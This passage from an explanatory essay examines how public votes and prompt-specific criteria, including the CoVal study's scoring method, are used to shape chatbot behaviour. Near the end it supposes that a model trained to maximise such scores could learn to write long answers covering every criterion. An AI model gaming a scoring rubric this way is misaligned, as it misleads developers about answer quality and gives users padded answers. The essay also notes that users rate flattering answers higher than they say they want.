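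One reply is that participants in the vote knew the results would become rules for training a chatbot, so their answers could have consequences. Another is that people don't always give the respectable answer. The posts that Milli's participants said they wanted included plenty of hostility towards their political opponents.

When people are asked about a rule for everybody, wanting to sound fair may not distort their answers. A driver who often speeds can sincerely vote for a speed limit. But her vote is poor evidence of how fast she will drive, just as a vote against flattery is poor evidence of how someone will rate a flattering answer.

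### Trade-offs that a vote leaves open

A list of popular principles doesn't settle what a model should do when two of them conflict. The public's constitution includes principles favoring clear, concise answers and balanced answers that reflect all sides. An answer about tax policy may not be able to fully satisfy both. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

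Asking about concrete responses helps, because each response balances competing concerns. But OpenAI found that its participants still judged cases in isolation. They could approve of an erotic story, for example, without considering children's safety or whether some users might become emotionally dependent on the assistant.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried using criteria for individual prompts, which are more specific than general principles but broader than rankings of particular responses. Participants in the OpenAI study had also rated such criteria from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the criteria included citing real trials and not implying that poorer people are lazy. The researchers combined these ratings to score any new response.

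The researchers tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the group's average ranking. As with headlines, stated answers predicted the group's preferences better than they predicted individual preferences.

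This is more encouraging than the PRISM results, likely in part because people wrote and rated their criteria after seeing actual responses to the same prompt. However, on the original four responses, the scores matched the group's order for only about 60% of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures because the sets of responses differed. The higher figure may depend on how they produced the new responses, some of which they had rewritten to meet the criteria.

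Criteria can conflict too. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. The researchers made a shorter list for each prompt, of up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria. The shorter list predicted preferences about as well as the full one, but it favours majority views.

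A model trained to maximise these scores might also learn to write long answers that cover every item, so Hitzig and colleagues recommend the scores mainly for diagnosis. Collecting them also took about 17 people per prompt, so a developer could use the method only for the few kinds of question where her users' principles and ratings disagree. If users say they want honest criticism of their business plans but rate praise higher, she could show them both kinds of answer to the same plan and ask them to write what a good answer should do.
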